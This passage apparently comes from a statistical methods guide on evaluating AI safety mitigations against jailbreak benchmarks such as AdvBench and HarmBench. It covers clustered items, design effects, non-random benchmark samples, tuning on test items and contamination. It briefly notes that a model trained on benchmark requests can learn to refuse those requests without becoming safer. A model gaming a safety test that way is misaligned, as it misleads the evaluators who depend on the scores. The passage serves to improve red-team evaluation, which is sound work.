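With 234 items and a correlation of 0.5, replacing Holm's first threshold with Dunnett's raises power from 80% to about 83%. At a correlation of 0.7, power rises to about 86%. Resampling should give similar gains when there are enough discordant pairs. If prompts are easy to write, the team can get the same benefit by adding a dozen or two and keeping Holm's procedure, which is easier to explain and to check from published p-values.

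Resampling makes more sense when the benchmark is fixed, when each item is a long agent task, or when the family contains many similar interventions. With 60 mitigations compared against one baseline and a correlation of 0.7 between comparisons, using Dunnett's critical value reduces the required number of items from 298 to about 250. The correlation could be even higher for 60 slight rewordings of one system prompt.

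The correlation is hard to predict before the run, so it is safer to plan with Bonferroni's threshold even if the analysis will use resampling. The team should also register the correction method and the random seed, because switching from Holm's procedure after seeing the results could make mitigation 6 pass.

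## When benchmark items are related to one another

The example requires 234 items if the items are independent. In many safety benchmarks, however, items come in clusters, or groups with a common origin. A mitigation that blocks one item in a cluster will probably block the others too, so the team needs more items.

### Where clusters come from

Benchmark developers create clusters when they paraphrase one harmful request, fill in one template many times, or set several tasks in the same simulated environment. Clusters also arise by accident, when developers collect prompts without checking for near-duplicates.

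Many of AdvBench's 520 prompts are near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity of every pair of prompts. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to another prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at 0.85, but the GSM8K sample it was compared with had only 3.5%.

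*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, counted distinct harmful behaviours instead and found 58 in AdvBench, or one for every nine prompts. The prompts are also spread unevenly across these behaviours. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) found that 24 of 500 AdvBench entries ask how to make a bomb, and warned that an attack may succeed or fail on all of them together.

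Similar wording is an imperfect guide to which items behave alike. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, compared the results of 8 to 14 language models on each of four benchmarks. Prompts with similar text tended to get similar results only on the benchmark for summarising news. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, prompts instead got similar results when human annotators had given similar explanations for a model's mistake, for example that it could not add.

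Ailem and colleagues also found that results were correlated across prompts on all four benchmarks, and that reweighting the prompts to allow for this moved some models by up to five places in the ranking. This correlation is weaker evidence of clusters than it seems, because they tested it by shuffling each model's results across prompts, which also removes ordinary differences in difficulty. Unrelated prompts would also appear correlated under this test if some were hard for every model and others easy. A safer way to find clusters is to group items by origin and then check whether outcomes within a group are more alike than chance would explain.

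### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, two items from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two. If it is 1, all items in a cluster have the same outcome.

Suppose each cluster has m items and each item's score has variance σ². The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances between different items, each of which is ρσ². That gives mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), whereas independent items would give mσ². The ratio is the design effect:

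design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys and notes that confidence intervals widen by a factor of its square root. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. Kaur cautions that using the effective sample size in an exact binomial formula is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between clusters, is more principled.

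In the running example, suppose the benchmark has five variants of each request and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 234 items carry as much information as about 106 independent ones.

If clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average size for m. The average can be far too low when a few clusters are large. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harm queries were redundant. It used the other 162 as the effective sample size and concluded that ordinary intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.11. The average-size formula gives the same factor if duplicates always have the same outcome, because the average group has 1.23 queries.

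But the three largest groups have 12, nine and seven queries, and a plain average over all 200 queries gives those groups extra weight. The better choice for m is the group size averaged over queries, which is 2.43. If duplicates always had the same outcome, intervals that treat the queries as independent would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56, and the 200 queries would be equivalent to only about 82 independent ones. To get an effective sample size of 162, the team would have to average the duplicates first so that each group counts once.

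### Correlated scores and correlated differences

The relevant correlation for comparing a mitigation with the baseline is the one among their item-level score differences. If both systems fail on all five variants of a request, the variants' scores are strongly correlated, but the differences are all zero.

Under the variances assumed earlier, ρ can be much higher for the scores than for the differences. The baseline's scores have a variance of 0.21, of which 0.07 is randomness in the answers. Variants of a request can share only the remaining 0.14, so ρ for the scores is at most 0.67. The differences have a variance of 0.17, of which variants can share only the item variance of 0.05, so ρ for the differences is at most 0.29. The example's value of 0.3 is therefore roughly the worst case, in which a mitigation has the same expected effect on all five variants. With five variants per request,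 a team that calculated ρ from the scores instead of the differences could get a design effect of 3.7 instead of 2.2.

The developers of *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, generated about 45 questions from each rule, and ρ for a model's accuracy averaged 0.90, which is extremely high. With a design effect of about 40, the whole benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and a model's 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that the top three models, which are within a point of each other, cannot be separated. This may be right, but intervals for single models can't establish it, because all three models answered the same questions and much of the shared difficulty cancels out of the differences between their scores.

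*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, avoids this mistake. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the design effect of 5.9 reduced the 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. The study does not apply this correction when it compares models, because every model answered the same prompts and the correction would go in the wrong direction. But pairing responses by prompt removes only the difficulty that the models share. If one model does unusually well on a certain kind of prompt, the paired differences are still correlated within that kind. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) accounts for this correlation by calculating ρ directly from the paired differences.

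### Testing clustered differences

Miller gives a standard error for paired differences that allows for clusters:

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of (d − average d) within the cluster)²),

where d is an item's difference and n is the number of items. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If a cluster's items all deviate in the same direction, the square of their total is large. If the deviations are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

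The earlier table for 130 items, in which 19 became safe and five became harmful, shows how much this can matter. Suppose those items are five variants of each of 26 requests, with these results:

| Net number of variants made safe | Requests |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 12 |
| −1 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 |

Attack success still falls by 10.8 points, but the standard error rises from 3.6 to 5.2 points. The p-value from the paired z-test rises from 0.0032 to 0.040, well above Holm's first threshold of 0.0042.

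McNemar's test also has a clustered version, by Durkalski and colleagues. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare patients' answers with their relatives' answers, because each pair had answered several questions. The test averages the differences within each cluster, divides the squared sum of these averages by the sum of their squares, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. For the 26 requests, the p-value is 0.057. Flipping the signs of whole clusters, as in the resampling method described earlier, gives an exact p-value of 0.075, compared with 0.0066 for the exact McNemar test on separate items.

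The same table gives an estimate of ρ. Let B be five times the variance of the 26 request averages (0.37) and W the average variance within requests (0.13). Then

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W) = 0.28.

Miller found the threefold increase in the standard error in Anthropic models' scores on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The increase was smaller on MGSM (1.88 times), which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and on RACE-H (1.10 times), which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. The MGSM increase implies a ρ of about 0.28. DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, yet the increase was much larger on DROP, so a team should measure ρ on its own benchmark rather than use the value from a similar one.

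### Why Holm's correction does not help

With a design effect of 2.2, the true standard error is 1.48 times the one the ordinary test uses. A result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is actually 1.32 away, and chance produces a result at least that far out 19% of the time. At Holm's first threshold for 12 comparisons, a result that appears to be 2.87 standard errors from zero is actually 1.93 away, and the false-positive rate for that comparison is 5.3% instead of 0.42%.

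| Comparisons in the family | Intended error rate of the first test | Actual error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 5.3% | 13 |
| 60 | 0.083% | 2.4% | 29 |
| 390 | 0.013% | 1.0% | 77 |

The stricter the threshold, the larger the relative error, because the tails of the normal curve thin out quickly. If none of the 12 mitigations has an average effect, Holm's procedure gives at least one false positive in about 48% of runs when the comparisons are independent, and in about 34% when their correlation is 0.5. The intended rate is 5%, and uncorrected tests on independent items would reach 46%.

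These figures apply to mitigations that help on some requests and hurt on others, with no effect on average. If a mitigation changes outcomes only through randomness in the answers, the changes are unrelated across variants, so ρ is zero for the differences and the ordinary test is valid.

### How many requests the team needs

To account for related items, the team multiplies the number of items by the design effect. With five variants per request and ρ at 0.3, the team needs 515 items instead of 234. These come from 103 requests and require 6,695 responses from the 13 systems instead of 3,042. If the team runs only 234 clustered items and uses a test that accounts for the clustering, power at the strictest threshold falls from 80% to about 36%.

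| Variants per request | Requests needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 234 |
| 2 | 153 | 306 |
| 5 | 103 | 515 |
| 10 | 87 | 870 |
| 20 | 79 | 1,580 |

Adding variants of each request reduces the number of requests needed, but never below about 70. After the first few, extra variants mostly average out randomness in the answers, as repeated answers to one request would. If the team can write new requests, one item per request is the most efficient design. Variants make sense if each request needs an expert to write it, or if the team wants to know whether a mitigation still works when a request is reworded.

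To estimate these quantities from earlier data, Miller replaces each variance in the sample-size formula with its clustered version. If the team uses only some of the earlier items, it should draw whole clusters, because a subset with one item per cluster contains no information about ρ.

### Predicting the loss of precision before a run

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict how much precision a team loses by drawing its items from fewer sources. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates with changeable details. It has 250 templates based on 100 original questions, and Qiu used 20 variants of each. A small mathematics model attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and varied only the number of templates.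 These are the results over 1,000 draws per design:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every design, although the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, it missed the true score about half the time.

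For the prediction, Qiu estimated ρ as 0.74 from 15 of the original questions and checked the result on the other 85. Under the simple design effect, the 10 × 10 design should have had 2.77 times the standard deviation of the 100 × 1 design, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The ratio was higher because the 100 × 1 design used a large share of the available templates, including 30 of 40 at one difficulty level, which left less room for chance and made that design unusually precise. After Qiu multiplied the variance between templates by the share of the pool left undrawn, the predicted ratio was 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16%.

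This finite-pool correction is right for estimating the score on the whole pool, as in Qiu's tests. A team that wants to draw conclusions about harmful requests outside its pool should omit the correction, because using most of the pool does not reduce uncertainty about other requests.

Qiu's other main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, with public results for 129 submitted systems. Tasks from the same repository were much less alike than variants of the same template, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. Still, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Results from ten earlier systems predicted a ratio of 1.27 between the two standard deviations, and the median measured ratio for the other 119 systems was 1.25. Results from three earlier systems predicted the ratio almost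 as well as results from ten.

Resampling whole clusters after the run, the bootstrap method that *evalci* offers for clustered intervals, works poorly when there are few clusters. On SWE-bench, 95% intervals from this bootstrap contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. With a single repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. Qiu got much better coverage by widening the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of a design effect estimated from other data. These intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

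The same adjustment failed for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. A safety team can't rely on this adjustment if it counts an item as harmful when any of several answers is harmful, because that is the same kind of score.

The formula can fit the data well even when shared sources are not the cause. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and let the mix of groups vary between draws. The formula predicted the extra spread fairly well (a ratio of 3.14 against a measured 2.87), although the groups are not shared sources. When every draw had the same mix, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time.

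*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates ρ from paired differences and treats a benchmark's 14 categories as clusters. Accounting for this clustering raises the number of questions needed to separate the fourth- and fifth-ranked models from 432 to 13,621, and the number of unresolved pairs from four of nine to six. The higher figures are relevant to claims about new categories, but they greatly overstate the uncertainty if every version of the benchmark would contain the same 14 categories in the same proportions.

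Qiu's recipe for planning an evaluation has four steps:

1. Label each item with its source, such as a template or an original request. Hold the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed so that it does not add to the variance.
2. Get item-level results from earlier systems, or run a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources. Keep the pilot's sources out of the evaluation.
3. Predict the standard deviation for each affordable combination of sources and items, and choose one that meets the target.
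4. After the run, widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Mark any-of-several scores such as pass@16 as uncalibrated.

It is easy to let the pilot and the evaluation share source questions by mistake. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates within each difficulty level, so most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the evaluation at another level. A new split without this overlap barely changed the main results but lowered the estimated ρ for pass@16 from 0.42 to 0.28, perhaps partly because the new pilot had fewer distinct questions. Similarly, a safety benchmark that applies several attacks to the same harmful requests needs to be split by request rather than by attack.

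A pilot can use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's pilot needed 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worth running only if the team reuses the estimate. A team that has already tested other mitigations on the benchmark has the data without making extra calls.

Qiu tested predictions for the scores of single systems, not for differences between two systems, so a team comparing mitigations has to estimate ρ from earlier differences. The value of ρ will also vary between mitigations. Among the SWE-bench systems, ρ for the scores mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. The team should plan for the largest value it considers plausible, as it should for the share of items that change outcome.

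### Verdicts that depend on the clusters

*RuntimeTickets* tested pairs of agent skills, one malicious and one harmless, on four combinations of agent software and language model. When it counted each attack run separately, the defence beat the list of permitted actions with a p-value of 0.03. Counting each pair once gave the p-value of 0.06 mentioned earlier. The pair-level analysis also used a somewhat different definition of a successful attack, so clustering is not the only reason for the change.

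Sometimes a team knows that its data are clustered but has no labels for the clusters. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *WHEN RUBRICS DO NOT DECIDE*. In their dataset, people compared pairs of chatbot responses, and one person could contribute several comparisons, but the data did not identify the participants. The team tested seven rules for predicting a person's overall preference from that person's ratings on four criteria. A rule qualified if Holm's procedure rejected the hypothesis that its error rate was 2.5% or more.

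Pan and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with smaller assumed sample sizes. The rule that gave a verdict most often had the largest of the seven p-values, 0.0397, and passed because Holm's last threshold is 5%. It failed when the effective sample was assumed to be 75% of the actual size, a design effect of only 1.33. The rule that gave a verdict next most often still passed with an effective sample only 5% of the actual size. These fractions are hypothetical, but they show that the first result depends on the items being independent, while the second hardly does.

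A team can do the same for its mitigations by converting each p-value to a number of standard errors, dividing by the square root of an assumed design effect, and converting back. In the earlier table of 12 p-values, five mitigations passed Holm's procedure, and the smallest p-value was 0.0002. A design effect of 2.2 raises that p-value to 0.012, which is above the first threshold, so none of the five would pass. The mitigation with the smallest p-value still passes only if the design effect is below about 1.7.

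## When benchmark items are not a random sample

The calculations so far treat benchmark items as a random draw from a larger set of harmful requests, but developers rarely choose items that way. How much this matters depends on whether the team wants to claim that a mitigation lowers attack success on these exact items (a fixed-benchmark claim) or across a wider set of requests (a population claim).

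### Two claims from one run

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The average score estimates both, but with different uncertainty.

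In the example, the variance of 0.17 consists of 0.05 from differences between items and 0.12 from randomness in the two systems' answers. Both parts matter for a population claim, because a different draw of items would have given a different average effect. Only the 0.12 matters for a fixed-benchmark claim, since a repeat of the run would use the same items. With 12 comparisons, this reduces the required number of items from 234 to 165.

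A team that can't add items can work out how many answers per item it needs from each system instead:

| Items in the benchmark | Answers per item, fixed-benchmark claim | Answers per item, population claim |
|---|---|---|
| 234 | 1 | 1 |
| 165 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 | 3 | no number is enough |

The ordinary paired test on single answers accounts for both item variance and answer variance, so it suits the population claim but is too conservative for the fixed-benchmark claim. A more powerful test of the fixed-benchmark claim needs a separate estimate of answer variance, which requires at least two answers per item.

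Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual intervals on GPQA-Diamond were valid for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar questions) but much too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

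They also fitted generalised linear mixed models, regressions that estimate an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question. These gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy but required extra assumptions. The method still treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, so narrower intervals are not evidence that the questions are representative.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An interval that treats a model's 495 answers as independent was typically about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for estimating performance on the fixed set. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of problems, so most of the variance lay between problems. These figures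 describe single models, not differences between two models.

The fixed-benchmark claim is easier to establish but easy to misread. Suppose a mitigation has the example's variances and no average effect on the wider population, but helps on some requests and hurts on others. Its average effect on any particular 234 items will not be exactly zero. With 20 answers per item from each system, a fixed-benchmark test at Holm's first threshold would show the mitigation to be helpful about 17% of the time, and harmful just as often. Nearly all of those results would be correct about the 234 items but would not help predict the mitigation's effect on other items.

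In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers the fixed benchmark the right target for comparing two models on the same problems or auditing a fixed bank of items. Wang accepts that target only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions. A safety team's list of known attacks that every release must resist is also such a case. A team choosing a mitigation for deployment is making a claim about the wider population of items, even if its test treats the benchmark as fixed.

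### Whether there is a wider population

Miller supposes that benchmark items are drawn from a superpopulation, which lets a team treat a score as a measure of an underlying skill. Random sampling from a defined set of tasks is uncommon. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 7.0% used only random sampling and 17.1% used it at least in part. Another 12.3% used only readily available datasets. The most common source was items the developers wrote themselves, which appeared in 43.3% of benchmarks.

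Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, had already criticized the same habit in criminology. A researcher with data from one women's shelter might treat its residents as a random sample of all the residents that similar social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman object that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary", and they call the reasoning circular because the researcher defines the population as whatever would make the sample random.

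They also showed that departures from independent sampling can distort standard errors even when they are hard to detect. In one simulation, each selection depended on a case picked from the previous four. The true standard error was about 60% larger than the usual formula gave, yet the correlation between neighbouring cases was only about 0.12. A developer who writes each harmful request with the last few in mind could create a similar pattern.

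Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* that p-values are "essentially uninterpretable" unless researchers can plausibly argue that their sample is random or equivalent to a random sample. Sterba (2009) notes that some psychology textbooks reject formal inference from non-random samples, while others permit it under certain conditions.

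The best defence of assuming a superpopulation is that it provides a useful test of whether a result depends on a handful of lucky items. Such a result is a poor basis for a decision, because another developer with the same instructions would have written different items. Treating the items as a random sample gives a rough idea of how much the result could vary for this reason. Zhou and colleagues take roughly this position. They used the most recent problems on a website, admit that treating these as a random draw is an idealisation, and report the fixed-benchmark result as well. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, likewise states that its intervals assume its 225 scenarios are representative.

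The critics' best reply is that hand-picked items mainly create bias, which adding more items of the same kind does not reduce. If developers write blunter requests than real attackers do, the benchmark will overstate how well a keyword filter works. Going from 100 such items to 10,000 would leave the overestimate about the same but make the p-value much smaller.

Both sides have a point, but language model evaluations partly avoid the shelter study's problem because the software draws the models' answers with a random number generator. A fixed-benchmark p-value therefore needs no imaginary population. It is the probability of a difference at least this large on a rerun with the same items, if the two systems had the same average chance of a harmful response on them. The population p-value is interpreted the same way but also assumes that the items were drawn at random. The team should state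 that assumption and justify it with what it knows about where the items came from, because a small p-value can't justify it.

A team can also make the population real. Suppose it has a pool of N harmful requests from its own logs and draws n of them at random. With one answer per item, the variance of the estimated effect is

(0.05 × (1 − n/N) + 0.12) / n.

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-pool correction that Qiu used, which Hirschauer and colleagues recommend when a sample exceeds 5% of its population. The formula gives the population variance of 0.17/n when n is tiny compared with N, and the fixed-benchmark variance of 0.12/n when the team uses the whole pool. With a pool of 1,000 requests, the team needs 219 items instead of 234, and its claim about those 1,000 requests doesn't depend on imagined sampling.

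### Items chosen because the baseline failed

A test that uses only the items the baseline failed is invalid, as explained earlier. The variances in the example show how large the error is.

Let p be the probability that the baseline responds harmfully to a given item. Its average across items is 0.30 and its variance between items is 0.14. An item enters the selection with probability p and fails again on a rerun with probability p. The expected share of selected items that fail again is therefore

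average of p² / average of p = (0.30² + 0.14) / 0.30 ≈ 77%.

Every selected item had a recorded failure, so the starting failure rate is 100% and a mitigation that does nothing appears to cut attack success by 23 points. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. About 70 of 234 items would be selected, and a useless mitigation would have a 99% chance of appearing to make at least nine of them safe, which is enough to pass Holm's first threshold. Most or all of 12 useless mitigations would therefore pass.

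A stricter selection rule reduces the error but does not remove it. If the team keeps only items on which the baseline failed three times in a row, and the harm probabilities follow a beta distribution, the baseline will fail again on 90% of them. The false improvement is ten points, the same size as the effect the team hopes to find.

As before, the remedy is to use only fresh baseline answers on the selected items. The mitigation that works in the example would have an attack success rate of 53% on these items (the 16% of all items on which both systems fail, divided by 30%). That is a real fall of 23 points from the fresh baseline's 77%, but it would look like a fall of 47 points if compared with the original 100%.

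Selection with a fresh baseline can save money. Because the effect is larger on these items, the team needs at most about 108 of them, provided that the two systems' outcomes are not negatively correlated. Finding 108 takes about 360 candidate items, but the total number of answers still falls from 3,042 to about 1,760. However, the result covers only requests on which the baseline tends to fail, so the team needs a separate check for items where the mitigation turns a safe answer into a harmful one.

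Selecting only items that a model answered correctly causes the opposite error. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) studies whether misleading cues change a model's answers, and its main measure counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. Some of those answers would probably have changed on a rerun without any cue, and doing that rerun would show how many.

### Tuning on the test items

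Suppose the team tries 20 wordings of each of its 12 mitigations on the full benchmark, then enters the best-scoring wording of each in the final test, reusing the same answers. Holm's procedure divides 5% among 12 comparisons, but the team selected those 12 wordings from 240. If no wording has any effect and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is about 39%, instead of the intended 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between results, it is about 12%.

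Holm's procedure corrects only for the p-values that the team enters, and the team has no p-values for the 228 discarded wordings. If the team had fixed all 240 wordings in advance, it could have set K to 240 and used about 352 items. In real tuning, each new wording depends on the scores of earlier ones, so there is no fixed list to count.

Running the chosen wordings again on the same items removes the luck that came from random answers, but not the luck that comes from the items, since a wording may suit these requests and not others. To remove that as well, the team needs held-out items that nobody uses until the mitigations are final.

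If the team splits its 234 items in half, tunes its mitigations on one half and tests them on the other, power at the strictest threshold drops from 80% to 40%. To keep 80% power, it needs 234 held-out items in addition to those it tunes on. If the team revises a mitigation after seeing the held-out result, those items become tuning items, and the next test needs new ones.

### Looking at partial results

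A team that checks its results during a run and stops as soon as a result is significant also has extra chances of a false positive. For a single comparison tested at 5%, five evenly spaced looks raise the false positive rate to about 14%. If the team applies Holm's full procedure at each of the five looks, its family-wise error rate could be as high as 25%.

The simplest sequential method divides the 5% among the looks before the run. Dividing it equally over five looks gives each one 1%, so the strictest threshold for 12 comparisons becomes 0.083% and the full run needs 298 items. If the division is instead 0.5% for one look halfway through and 4.5% for the end, the full run needs only 238 items, four more than without the early look. A mitigation with the expected ten-point effect then has a 19% chance of passing at the halfway point.

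The winner's curse is also stronger at an early look, because the measured fall must be at least 13.3 points for a mitigation to pass at the halfway point. Confidence sequences are intervals that remain valid however often the team looks, so the team can check after every item, but they are wider than ordinary confidence intervals.

The team can at any time drop a mitigation that is doing badly without raising the error rate, as long as K stays at 12. The items also have to run in random order. If the first half contains only fraud requests, an early look tests the mitigations only on fraud.

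### Public items and hidden ones

Public benchmark items can enter a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect a mixture of memorisation, real generalisation and reliance on surface patterns. Bean and colleagues point out that reusing old items makes it more likely that a model has trained on them, and 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

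In a comparison of mitigations, the underlying model's exposure to the benchmark partly cancels out because the baseline uses the same model. Mitigations that involve training pose a greater danger. If the training data include the benchmark's requests, the model may learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer on others, and the improvement would still appear every time the benchmark was rerun.

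*CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that could reveal this. For each public item, the audit subtracts the average score on independently written fresh versions from the score on the original, then averages these gaps across the benchmark. A gap doesn't prove that the model saw the benchmark in training, because the fresh versions might be harder. A team testing mitigations could compare the fall in attack success on public items with the fall on fresh versions. This cancels any difference in difficulty that affects the system equally with and without the mitigation. If the two falls are unrelated across items, detecting a ten-point gap between them in a single test takes about 267 items, each with a fresh version.

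Hidden test sets prevent exposure more directly. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests voluntarily submitted models on data the developers can't see. Outside organisations can contribute datasets, and NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. The evaluation began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST aims to eventually cover hundreds of tasks.

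The first tasks, according to NIST's *FAQs*, involve quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so the programme does not yet help a team that needs harmful requests as test items. NIST also warns against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new ones. Hiding items prevents developers from training on them but doesn't make the items representative. A developer who can submit many versions can still tune to the hidden items by keeping the version that scores best.

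### Matching the benchmark to a stated use

Kaur argues that a safety test predicts behaviour in deployment only if its inputs represent those the system will meet there. A team that knows roughly what its users ask for can work towards this by reweighting. Suppose 60% of the items concern hacking and 40% concern fraud, and a mitigation lowers attack success by 14 points on hacking and four on fraud. The average is the familiar ten points. If only 20% of the harmful requests in actual use concern hacking, the relevant figure is

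0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 4 = 6 points.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because the result now depends mostly on the 94 fraud items. The 234 items give about the same precision as 140 items in the right proportions. If a six-point difference would still matter, the team needs about 650 items in those proportions to detect it with 80% power at the strictest Holm threshold. The team also has to fix the weights before the run, because choosing them afterwards would let it favour whichever category a mitigation did best on.

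Stratified sampling gives each category the right proportion from the start. The team divides the population into categories and draws items at random within each. Hirschauer and colleagues explain that this lowers the standard error because differences between categories no longer add to it. The team can also draw extra items from a category with more variable results, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it draws 10% of hacking requests and 20% of fraud requests, each hacking item represents ten requests and each fraud item represents five.

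Those weights require known selection probabilities, which Berk and Freedman consider hard to imagine for convenience samples. Nobody knows the probability that a developer would have thought of a particular request. Reweighting by category can correct the balance between hacking and fraud, but if the fraud items are all cruder than real attempts, they all bias the result in the same direction, and reweighting can't remove that bias.

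Reweighting can't account for requests that the benchmark leaves out. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, whose questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. No weighting of those questions would show how a model performs on harder numbers. If the benchmark has no items for a tenth of the harmful requests in use, then even if the six-point fall on the other nine tenths were known exactly, the overall effect could be anything from a fall of 15.4 points to a rise of 4.6, and only items of the missing kind could narrow that range.
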